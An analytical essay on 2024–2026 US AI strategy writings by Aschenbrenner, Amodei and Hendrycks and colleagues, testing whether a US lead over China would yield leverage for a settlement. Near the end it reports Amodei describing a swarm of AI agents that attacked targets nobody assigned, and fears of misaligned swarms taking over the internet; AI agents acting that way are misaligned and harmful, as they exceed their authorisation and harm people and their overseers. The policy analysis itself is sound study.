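# The assumption that leverage grows with an AI lead in US strategy writings of 2024–2025

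## Which writings argue for a US lead, and what do they mean by leverage?

In 2024 and 2025, several people close to the American AI industry argued that the United States and its allies should get ahead of China in AI and then use their lead to obtain an agreement from China and other states. The leading AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some of their researchers expect superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to follow soon after. The writers reason that a state that had such systems first might gain a large economic and military advantage, and might then be able to set terms for other states. Most of them assume that a larger lead would bring better terms, but political scientists who study bargaining between states have reasons to doubt that it always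 would.

### The texts

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays released on 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that superintelligence would follow within a few years, and that an American-led coalition of democracies had to get there first. He had worked at OpenAI, on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that the United States should use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

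In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about medicine, mental health and poverty. In a short section on peace and governance, he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gains an AI lead and trades the benefits of the technology for support. He wants the lead so that democracies can "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world.

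The third text, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), was published for policymakers and strategists on 7 March 2025 and revised that April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They too believe that a state far enough ahead could "reshape world affairs on its own terms", but they consider this a danger that other states would act to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore unusual in this group. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explicitly excludes MAIM from the strategies it criticises, arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

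It is hard to tell how much these texts changed minds. In May 2024, a month before *Situational Awareness*, a think tank that Schmidt had started published a national technology strategy with "Strategic Victory" in its title. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the two and concludes that Aschenbrenner was probably influential but that mainstream policy discussion was already moving toward his position. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, saw it spreading among national-security officials, AI safety researchers and technologists. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he credits the word "entente" to Amodei and to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and adds that others privately call the same idea "hegemony" or "crush China".

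Two official documents set a lead as the goal without specifying what the United States would ask of China once it had one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a sentence from the Commission's report about "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, but that sentence gives no use for the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such a project would seek a "strategic monopoly" on power, which goes well beyond the quoted words. The goal of the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), is American dominance in AI, with global standards and economic and military benefits as the expected reward. The plan contains no proposal for a bargain with China.

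### Lead, leverage and settlement

A *lead* is how far one side's AI is ahead of another's. In these texts, the *leader* is usually the United States with its allies, and the *rival*, the side behind, is usually China.

*Leverage* is how much one side can improve on the terms it already has by making threats or offers to another. If an employee earning $50,000 a year shows her employer a $60,000 offer from another firm, and the employer matches it to keep her, her leverage is $10,000. A colleague who already earns $65,000 would gain nothing by showing the same offer. Likewise, a strong country may have little to gain from threats because what it already has reflects its strength.

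Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei uses the word "leverage" when describing his bargain. Aschenbrenner writes of offering a deal, and Amodei of a stick and a carrot. Hendrycks and colleagues do use the word, but the leverage they describe comes from threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, which a state can do even if it is behind. They write that this threat gives a state "the leverage to demand transparency measures", such as inspections.

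A *settlement* is an agreement between leader and rival on both AI and the distribution of power that results from it. Aschenbrenner sketches one in the chapter *The Project*. Other states would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they use AI. In return, the American-led side would share the peaceful benefits and commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

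*Deterrence* uses a threat to prevent an action, as when a shopkeeper puts up a notice that she prosecutes thieves. *Compellence*, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, uses a threat to make the other side do or give up something, as when she tells a man who stole a coat to bring it back by Friday or she will call the police. Someone who reads the notice and steals nothing loses no face, since nobody need know he was tempted, while the man with the coat has to return it in person. He also has to trust that she won't call the police anyway once she has it.

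Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's strategies both require compellence, because they aim to make China abandon a competition it is already in. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on deterrence, because they want the prospect of sabotage to keep any state from seeking dominance.

### Months, capability and computing power

Aschenbrenner describes a lead in terms of time, capability and computing power. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress became very fast. Those few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI substantially above it. He also expects the West's better algorithms to be worth as much as having a cluster (a large set of AI chips working together) 10 or even 100 times bigger.

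These measures convert into one another only at a given speed of progress. Aschenbrenner counts in "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimates that each of the two factors grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Together that makes about one order of magnitude a year. If the leader has R times the rival's effective compute, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the lead in years is

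T = log₁₀(R) / g

With g = 1, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one year and a hundredfold advantage a lead of two. But Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress five or more orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress into one year. With g = 5, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of only 2.4 months, and a two-month lead is an advantage of nearly sevenfold, compared with about 1.5-fold at g = 1. A six-month lead can therefore mean a small or an enormous difference in power, depending on when it is measured.

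A side can also lead on one measure and trail on another. Aschenbrenner writes that China has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China might therefore build the largest clusters while American companies kept the better algorithms. A spy who stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, could erase a lead in capability overnight without changing the difference in chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on both capability and chips, since a state needs good systems and enough chips to run many copies of them. Amodei calls for a "clear advantage", even if only a temporary one, without saying how to measure it. The ways he lists to get it include scaling quickly and blocking adversaries' access to chips.

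### From a lead to a settlement

Whatever the measure, a lead produces a settlement only if five links hold:

1. The lead becomes military or economic power. Somebody has to turn better AI into weapons, intelligence or factory output.
2. The power improves the leader's prospects in a conflict. New weapons have to count against the forces the rival already has. Some of the authors expect a *decisive advantage*, superiority large enough to defeat a rival whatever it does, in some versions including its nuclear forces.
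3. The rival sees this. A government that doubts the leader's new weapons, or has never heard of them, has no reason to pay for peace.
4. The rival concedes before it acts. While the lead is still growing it can sabotage the leader's project, steal from it or go to war.
5. The concession lasts. Neither side later finds it worthwhile to break the agreement, and the rival can expect as much when it signs.

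Most of the argument in these writings is for the first two links. Aschenbrenner describes at length what superintelligence would do to armies, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the "superweapons" it might produce. The remaining links get far less space. Aschenbrenner covers them in one paragraph, whose central claim is that China and other adversaries will "know they won't win" and so will negotiate. He mentions that they might attempt last-ditch sabotage, and presents the deal as a way to avoid it. Amodei expects the coalition's worst adversaries to end up isolated and "better off taking the same bargain" as everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, specifically criticize the fourth link, objecting that a Manhattan Project for AI "assumes that rivals will acquiesce".

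A strong case for the first two links gives little support to the whole chain. If each link has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, all five hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A larger lead may also strengthen some links and weaken others. In an invented example, a small lead gives links 1 and 2 a 60% chance each and the other three 80% each, so the chain holds 18% of the time. A large lead raises links 1 and 2 to 90% each, but the rival now has more to fear and more reason to strike early, so link 4 falls to 30%. The chain then holds 16% of the time, although the leader is much more powerful. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why the claim that a larger lead brings a better settlement needs its own defence, separate from the claim that it brings more power.

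### When an assumption is implicit

An assumption is implicit in a text when the conclusion depends on it but the author neither states nor defends it. For example, "The shop closes at six and it's half past five, so we can still get milk" is only right if the shop is less than half an hour away. You can find such an assumption by denying it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If the shop is an hour away, it will close before we arrive, so we can't get milk there.

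Links 3, 4 and 5 are all necessary in this sense. If the rival misjudges the balance, strikes early or goes back on the agreement, the leader has its power but no settlement. It is harder to say whether the writings leave these links unstated. Aschenbrenner states the third when he writes that adversaries will know they cannot win, but he gives no reason to believe it. On the fifth, he would guarantee noninterference in the rival's affairs, but he doesn't explain why a much weaker rival should rely on the guarantee.

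The general rule that a larger lead brings better terms could mean two things. Terms might improve a little with every month of lead, or they might stay the same until the leader is certain to win and then improve all at once. Aschenbrenner would make his offer when "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", which fits the second reading. If he is right, an extra month that leaves the leader short of that point would win no concessions from China. He still values such months because they would give American developers time to slow down and make their own systems safe.

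## What does Situational Awareness assume a lead would buy?

Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that the United States can reach a settlement with China and have time to make its AI systems safe. Both depend on his claim that a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons.

### How a year of AI becomes decades of weapons

Aschenbrenner expects that once AI systems have automated AI research and become superintelligent, billions of them will work day and night as scientists and engineers, many of them on weapons. He thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Robots would also take over physical labour, so the leader could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

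Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how large a technological lead has to be to decide a war. An American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a ground war of 100 hours. By the paper's figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead. The paper puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much. The comparison is evidence only about who would win a war, since Iraq had not given in to the threat of one.

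If military technology advances s times as fast as it used to, a lead of T years in AI opens a gap in weapons of

G = s × T

years. A century in a decade means s = 10, so a two-year lead is worth 20 years of weapons and a three-year lead 30, which matches the Gulf War. A one-year lead is worth only ten, unless research goes faster still. Three months come to two and a half years, and the leader would need s = 80 to turn them into 20.

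His claim that a few months might be enough therefore needs a basis other than accumulated weapons research. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before the AIs were in wide use, or help make drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader. He was more hesitant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Patel released on the same day as the essays. There he was fairly confident about a two-year lead with robots and said an earlier decisive advantage was possible, citing the few hundred Spaniards who toppled the Aztec Empire.

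Whether China would accept a bargain depends heavily on nuclear weapons. A state that could still destroy American cities would have little reason to accept terms, even if it had lost every other kind of battle. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably remove this protection too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. He lists these possibilities without calculations to show that any of them would work.

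### What each side would give

Aschenbrenner describes the deal in two chapters, and he went into more detail about China in the interview.

| Where he describes it | What the American-led side gives | What China and others give |
|---|---|---|
| *The Free World Must Prevail* | Non-interference in their affairs; a share of the peaceful benefits | Nonproliferation and safety norms |
| *The Project* | A share of the peaceful benefits; a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against them | No superintelligence projects of their own; safety commitments; limits on AI with both civilian and military uses |
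| Interview with Patel | Respect and freedom to run their own affairs; shared benefits; a permitted share of computing power | A limit on computing power, with AI systems helping to enforce it; an end to the arms race; a US-led world order |

Situational Awareness models the offer of shared benefits on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with nuclear energy to states that renounced nuclear weapons. It also calls for a tighter alliance to build superintelligence, modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO a broader industrial base. Pooling these would lengthen the lead, while offering to share the benefits with countries outside the alliance would give them less reason to race.

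The versions differ on what China would keep. In *The Project*, China gives up superintelligence altogether, but in the interview it keeps some fixed ratio of computing power and could presumably continue developing AI within that limit. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips is in a very different position from one with no programme.

Non-interference is also an odd thing to offer China, which largely has it already because attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous. Under the deal, China would get some of the benefits of superintelligence, but it would give up the chance to build its own and rely on an American promise for the security its missiles now provide. The leader's leverage comes from being able to take away that security, so the deal is only as strong as the claim that a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence.

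Aschenbrenner's terms for China don't get harsher as the American lead grows. He told Patel that he would offer China "your slice of the galaxy" at the moment of greatest American superiority. He seems to want a large lead so that China accepts the offer, and he shows no interest in using the lead to extract more.

### Spending the same months twice

*Situational Awareness* also assumes that a lead would give the United States time. Aschenbrenner wants the country to be able to "cash in" part of its lead during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Developers might delay for six months, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He writes that a two-month lead leaves no margin for this and that a two-year lead might make all the difference.

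A rival can catch up while the leader pauses to work on safety. A leader that starts 24 months ahead and pauses for six months still has an 18-month lead, which is within the range Aschenbrenner considers decisive. After the same pause, a leader that starts eight months ahead has a two-month lead, and he thinks a leader in that position would almost certainly race without restraint.

How much of its capability advantage a leader loses by pausing depends on how fast its rival is advancing. At the ordinary rate estimated in Situational Awareness, about one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, a rival would shrink the advantage by a factor of about three in six months. A rival in its own intelligence explosion, gaining five orders of magnitude a year, would shrink it by a factor of about 300. A leader that pauses therefore loses much more of its advantage to a close rival than to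 one that is far behind, and the close rival is the one it most needs leverage over.

A settlement would solve this problem, since a leader whose rival has agreed to stop can take as long as it likes. But the settlement would have to come before the hardest safety decisions, which Aschenbrenner expects in the middle of the intelligence explosion, quite possibly before either side has clearly won. Each month of delay at that point would also postpone the settlement offer he proposes.

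Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that a government would spend such a lead on safety. The post draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security, and extraordinary measures become acceptable, when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens their survival. To get the money and secrecy for a government project, its supporters would have to persuade Washington that losing to China threatens the nation's survival. Officials who believed this would find it hard to slow down later, however far ahead they were. Deogin cites as precedents the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb project had failed, and the Cold War "missile gap", which Americans feared although it did not exist.

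Aschenbrenner anticipates some of this. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay to a training run just as they hear that China has stolen the model's weights. He prefers to leave such decisions to a government because competing companies would have to coordinate before any of them could safely slow down, but he admits he isn't confident a government would be competent. Neither he nor Deogin can point to a government that has had such a lead in AI, so their disagreement depends on how far the nuclear cases apply to AI.

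### Breakout and first strikes

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout, which means building what an agreement forbids fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, would be too easy. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s worked because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads. He told Patel that a state with 10,000 warheads and one that had cheated its way to 20,000 could still destroy each other. If both had agreed to have none, a single hidden bomb would have destabilized the agreement. He thinks an AI treaty would be like an agreement to have no warheads, since a state that secretly restarted its programme could win outright if it got a few months ahead.

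But his own deal is also an arms control agreement, and as *The Project* describes it, China would stay at zero. A large enough lead could make it stable. Suppose the leader stands still and a cheating rival closes one month of the gap every month. If inspectors take D months to discover the cheating, the leader is still ahead at that point as long as D is smaller than the lead. With a 24-month lead and six months to detection, the leader has 18 months to respond. With a three-month lead and the same detection time, the rival overtakes the leader before anyone notices. Patel pointed out that satellites can see large data centres and that other states could estimate their power use, which would make D shorter. A long lead does help here, provided the leader hasn't already used it up on safety.

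A lead doesn't protect a country that is still pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner writes in a note that there will be a limited window before someone gets irreversibly ahead, and "a big incentive" to disable enemy clusters before it closes. In his interview with Patel, he said the worst moment would be when the United States has superintelligence running in a data centre but doesn't yet have robot factories or new defences. A data centre can't hide like a submarine, and Patel suggested that a cruise missile could destroy even a 100-gigawatt one.

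*Situational Awareness* proposes protecting the data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did for West Berlin, though it calls this a terrible option. A country that has to risk nuclear war to protect its data centres doesn't yet have the dominance that is supposed to make China negotiate.

### Can the offer come early enough?

Aschenbrenner wants his offer to prevent a last-ditch attack, so he must expect that China could still do serious harm even once an American victory is clear. Realizing that they are losing gives Chinese leaders a reason to attack as well as a reason to negotiate, so the offer has to reach them after they realize it but before they attack.

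We can use the dates in *Situational Awareness* to estimate how long the danger would last. The paper expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, superintelligence by 2030, and the current American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. If victory becomes clear when the first superintelligence works, and new defences take another year or two, then during that time China would know it was going to lose and could still hit the data centres. An offer at the end of this period would come too late to prevent a strike.

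Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel that the United States could make China an offer earlier, once it had made the outcome clear by locking down its secrets and building a 100-gigawatt cluster, with the natural gas to power it. It could do all of this before superintelligence exists. An offer at that stage might come before China had much reason to attack, but the United States would have less leverage. China would still have a working nuclear deterrent, and it would have to trust a prediction of American victory from an opponent that had just hidden its best research.

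Making the offer earlier therefore lowers the risk of an attack but weakens China's reasons to accept. Aschenbrenner gives no rule for when to make it. If a few months can decide everything, making it half a year too early or too late could ruin the plan. He acknowledges "a real chance" that the final stage of the race coincides with a world war, perhaps one that begins over Taiwan.

### The critics, and what a defender can answer

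In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) argues that if an AI lead did promise a decisive advantage, China and Russia would probably attack first rather than wait for the United States to become a permanent hegemon. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. He also argues that a race only makes sense if someone can win it, and that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He recommends cooperation, citing the channel on AI that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open in November 2023 and warnings from Chinese scientists about reckless AI development.

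A defender can accept much of this. Aschenbrenner writes about first strikes, and one of his main reasons for wanting a long lead is that controlling superintelligence is, as he says, an unsolved problem. He would add that if the United States stopped and China carried on, the danger would remain, because the United States would then have to choose between striking and losing. This is a fair answer to a proposal that the United States stop alone, but Brakel proposes cooperation with China, and says it would be foolish if China were going to race ahead regardless.

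Deogin argues that the United States could avoid a preemptive Chinese strike if it became able to defeat China's nuclear forces before China realised this was close. But a project large enough to do that would be hard to hide, unless China failed to grasp what superintelligence meant. In that case, there would be much less need to race. A defender of Situational Awareness might reply that Chinese leaders could understand the technology and still misjudge how close the Americans were, especially if the laboratories were secure. That might protect the data centres for a while, but China would also not know that it had lost, and so would have no reason to take the deal.

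This argument assumes the claim about nuclear weapons is true, although a commenter on *Against Aschenbrenner* doubted that tiny drones could carry enough battery power to do much against nuclear forces. Deogin does dispute the order of events, arguing that an agreement may be easier to reach before anyone has the technology. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union wouldn't give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. If Deogin is right, Aschenbrenner would start negotiating just when the growing American lead had made agreement harder.

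In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise argue against racing from the assumptions used to justify it: if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risk of war between great powers. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Good inspections could therefore be enough to prevent a race.

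Other critics worry that the argument could help cause the race it predicts. *The Leopold Model* objects that Aschenbrenner's reasoning turns much possible cooperation into inevitable conflict, and that he doesn't ask whether such reasoning is the cause of the race. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warns that leaders who expect a short, existential contest could justify almost anything to win it. This warning doesn't depend on the weaknesses of mid-2024 models, as much of his case against AGI by 2027 did. Aschenbrenner anticipates the objection by saying that his main claim is descriptive, because governments will take over once they see what AI can do. But he also urges the United States to lead and to build the clusters at home, so he isn't only describing events.

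Aschenbrenner's best argument against an early treaty is still the risk of breakout, and its strength depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If three months are enough, a treaty between equals would be fragile. But a rival would then have very little time between noticing that it was behind and losing for good, and the United States might have only weeks to make the offer he proposes and get it accepted. If it takes two or three years, China would have time to consider the offer, but inspectors would also have time to catch a cheat, and the treaty he dismisses would seem much less fanciful.

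## What does the case for a democratic entente assume?

Amodei also expects a lead to get China to accept terms, but he would approach China last, after recruiting most of the world. He sets out the strategy in a short passage in the "Peace and governance" part of *Machines of Loving Grace*. A footnote credits the strategy's name to a then-unpublished RAND paper, but the debate since has been about Amodei's version.

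### One bargain or two

The coalition would begin by securing the supply chain for AI, scaling up fast, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which he calls the carrot, in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they preferred to give up competing with democracies.

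Amodei says the entente's adversaries would take "the same bargain as the rest of the world", but he describes two bargains. Countries that join early have to support the promotion of democracy, while the adversaries only have to stop competing. If the bargain were the same, the Chinese Communist Party would have to back a strategy for replacing governments like itself. If China only had to stop competing, it could keep its form of government, as it could under Aschenbrenner's deal. Amodei doesn't say whether it could also keep its own advanced AI.

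### Defeat, benefits and isolation

China might accept in order to avoid losing a war, to get benefits it couldn't produce itself, or to escape isolation. Amodei doesn't separate these reasons, but a larger lead strengthens some of them more than others.

The threat of defeat does grow with the lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later wrote that a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind might be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He pictures the leader's AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone production and weapons research.

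But China can avoid fighting a superior enemy by not starting a war, unless it thinks the coalition might attack first. Military superiority would therefore do more to deter an invasion of Taiwan than to make China stop competing in AI. To make China stop competing, the coalition would have to threaten China, a nuclear power, over its AI programme, or at least leave it unsure whether the coalition might attack, and Amodei makes no such threat.

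Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country against powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that its victim wouldn't use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. Amodei is worried about democracies facing an autocracy armed with AI, but a Chinese general could make the same argument about the democratic coalition. A lead big enough to raise such doubts in Beijing would give the coalition much more leverage than a smaller one. As long as China trusted its nuclear missiles, a few extra months of lead might add very little leverage.

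The carrot depends on how long China would otherwise have to wait. If the benefits are worth v a month to China, and it would take T months to produce them itself, the offer is worth roughly

V = v × T

So the value of the carrot grows with the lead in time. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind. With v = 1, the carrot is worth about 6.5, compared with 36 if China were three years behind. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories so closely. Chinese developers learn from American releases, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Cutting off all such channels would about double the value of the carrot, even if American AI got no better.

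This is only a rough measure. China is short of chips, so it might match an American model and still be unable to run enough copies to get the same benefits. A coalition would also struggle to withhold some benefits, because once a new drug is on sale, other countries can buy it or copy it. Nor can a coalition demand much in return for something China is about to make itself. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them.

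How isolated China becomes depends mainly on how many countries join the coalition and what China needs from them. A coalition with a one-year lead that included most of China's trading partners might hurt China more than a handful of countries with a five-year lead. A bigger lead helps indirectly, because it gives other countries more reason to join. But if Chinese systems are only six months behind, a country that dislikes the coalition's conditions can use Chinese systems instead and give up very little.

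The coalition can also deny China chips without a lead in AI, as long as its members control the factories and equipment. Denying chips is the most concrete form of isolation in Amodei's essays. Export controls can weaken China whatever it does, but they give the coalition leverage only if China can get them lifted by making concessions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away, which leaves nothing to bargain over. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, he proposes that coalition members share chips freely with one another and admit less naturally aligned countries that meet the coalition's standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, so in principle China could get the chips by joining too. But he expects export controls to work for no more than a few years, because China will eventually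 build its own chips.

### What the Chinese government would risk

The political scientist Anders Corr supports Amodei's plan. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) proposes offering China the civilian benefits of AI on condition that it stop its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr concedes that this may sound unlikely, and he makes it conditional on the democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI. He thinks the benefits could then be so large that Beijing might lift its censorship voluntarily.

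But Chinese leaders can read the plan too. If accepting the benefits raises their chance of losing power by r, and they value staying in power at L, they should accept only if

v × T > r × L

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose v = 1, L = 200 and r = 10%. The leaders' expected loss from the deal is then 20, so they would refuse it if the coalition were 6.5 months ahead and accept it if the coalition were 36 months ahead. But a larger lead might also make the coalition's AI better at defeating censorship. If that raised r to 20%, the expected loss would be 40, and they would refuse even at 36 months. A longer lead can therefore make the offer both more valuable and more dangerous to accept.

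Corr could reply that refusing would also be dangerous, because people who saw the rest of the world cured of diseases might turn on a government that kept the cures from them. That gives the party good reason to want the medicines, but it would still have reason to keep out software that undermines censorship. The party has managed something like this before. Corr quotes Amodei recalling that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, which "very much didn't happen".

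Amodei's 2026 essays would make the offer harder for Beijing to accept. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supports helping democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that people will no longer be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more reassuring because coalition members would keep full authority over their own affairs, but they would have to reject repression that uses AI. Amodei describes China as a high-tech surveillance state, so joining would mean giving up one of the tools its government uses to stay in power. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the coalition wouldn't then ask for more.

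### If nobody can control the AI

Tegmark thinks the entente would fail before it could make China an offer. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. On this view, a lead in uncontrolled AI gives no leverage, because the leader can't direct the power it is supposed to use as a threat or share.

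He proposes that each country require developers to show they can control a system before releasing it. He expects the United States and China to ban uncontrollable AGI at home because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. Both would then have a reason to stop everyone else from building it. Meanwhile, they could keep developing powerful but controllable tools for medicine, industry and defence.

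Several people who replied to Tegmark doubted that governments would see their interests this way. If American leaders think China will build AGI anyway, they may accept some risk of losing control of it to avoid Chinese dominance. Either government could also set strict standards for commercial products while secretly building AGI for its military.

One commenter argued that racing could be rational even if AI were quite likely to escape control. It depends on how likely that is, how bad a Chinese victory would be, and whether China would stop if the United States did. Let p be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, whoever is racing, and c the chance that China holds back if the United States does. Give an American victory with control a value of 1, restraint on both sides 0.8, a Chinese victory with control 0.2, and loss of control 0. If the United States is sure to win whenever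 it races and keeps control, then

value of racing = 1 − p

value of holding back = 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c)(1 − p)

According to Corr, Amodei estimated in 2023 that there was a 10 to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity. If the risk is 25%, racing is better for the United States unless China is more than about 92% likely to hold back too. If the risk is 70%, holding back is better once China is more than about 32% likely to do the same. If China is certain to race, the United States should race at any risk below 100%.

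This weakens Tegmark's case against racing but gives little support to Amodei's bargain. On these values, with p = 90% and China certain to race, the United States would be right to race too. But it would still have a 90% chance of losing control, so it would be unlikely to get a lead it could bargain with.

Other replies questioned whether the race was suicidal, citing published plans for aligning or controlling advanced AI. Tegmark answered that these plans lack the quantitative safety guarantees that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors. He said it would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, even for someone who thought permanent dictatorship more likely than extinction.

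Since then, Amodei has become more worried about controlling AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned them. He fears that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. But he still thinks developers can make the technology safe with enough care and time, so he wants to slow the race without losing it.

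### Holding the lead, and spending it

In January 2025, after DeepSeek's releases, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk). He also suggested that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help build better AI.

A permanent lead would change what the lead is worth in a negotiation. If China expects the lead to last two years, it can refuse a deal and wait for the benefits. If it expects never to catch up, it loses much more by refusing, but it also has more to gain from catching up or interfering before the lead becomes permanent. Amodei returned to this possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), warning of a "runaway advantage" and arguing that no authoritarian country should be the first to have one.

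In the same essay, he is pessimistic about getting China to agree to anything. If the democracies stopped developing AI, he writes, authoritarian countries would carry on, and "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop". He argues that the technology is enormously valuable and that there is no way to enforce an agreement. He proposes instead to deny those countries chips, which would give democracies a buffer of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully.

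This doesn't quite contradict *Machines of Loving Grace*. The adversaries there give up only "eventually", when they face isolation and a stronger enemy, and overwhelming military power might provide the missing enforcement. But if AI is too valuable for China to give up now, it will be even more valuable by the time the coalition makes its offer. The buffer avoids this problem because it only requires China to be slower, which doesn't depend on China's agreement.

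*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, proposes the coalition again. Amodei wants the appeal of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily. If some regimes never join, he thinks the coalition will still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. A lead would therefore help the democracies even if it gave them no leverage over China. An Anthropic paper with two scenarios for 2028 likewise says the task is largely to avoid squandering an existing advantage.

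In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The democracies' lead limits how far they can slow down by themselves. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs tighter controls on chips and action against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

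Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two for safety work. In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, he estimated that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his own rule, a one-year delay would use up even a 12-month lead, and a longer delay would require a longer lead or an agreement with China.

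The rule may be too strict, though. ChinaTalk points out that if American laboratories slow down or hold back their models, Chinese laboratories have less to copy. If copying puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, delaying American releases by six months might leave the gap roughly unchanged. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

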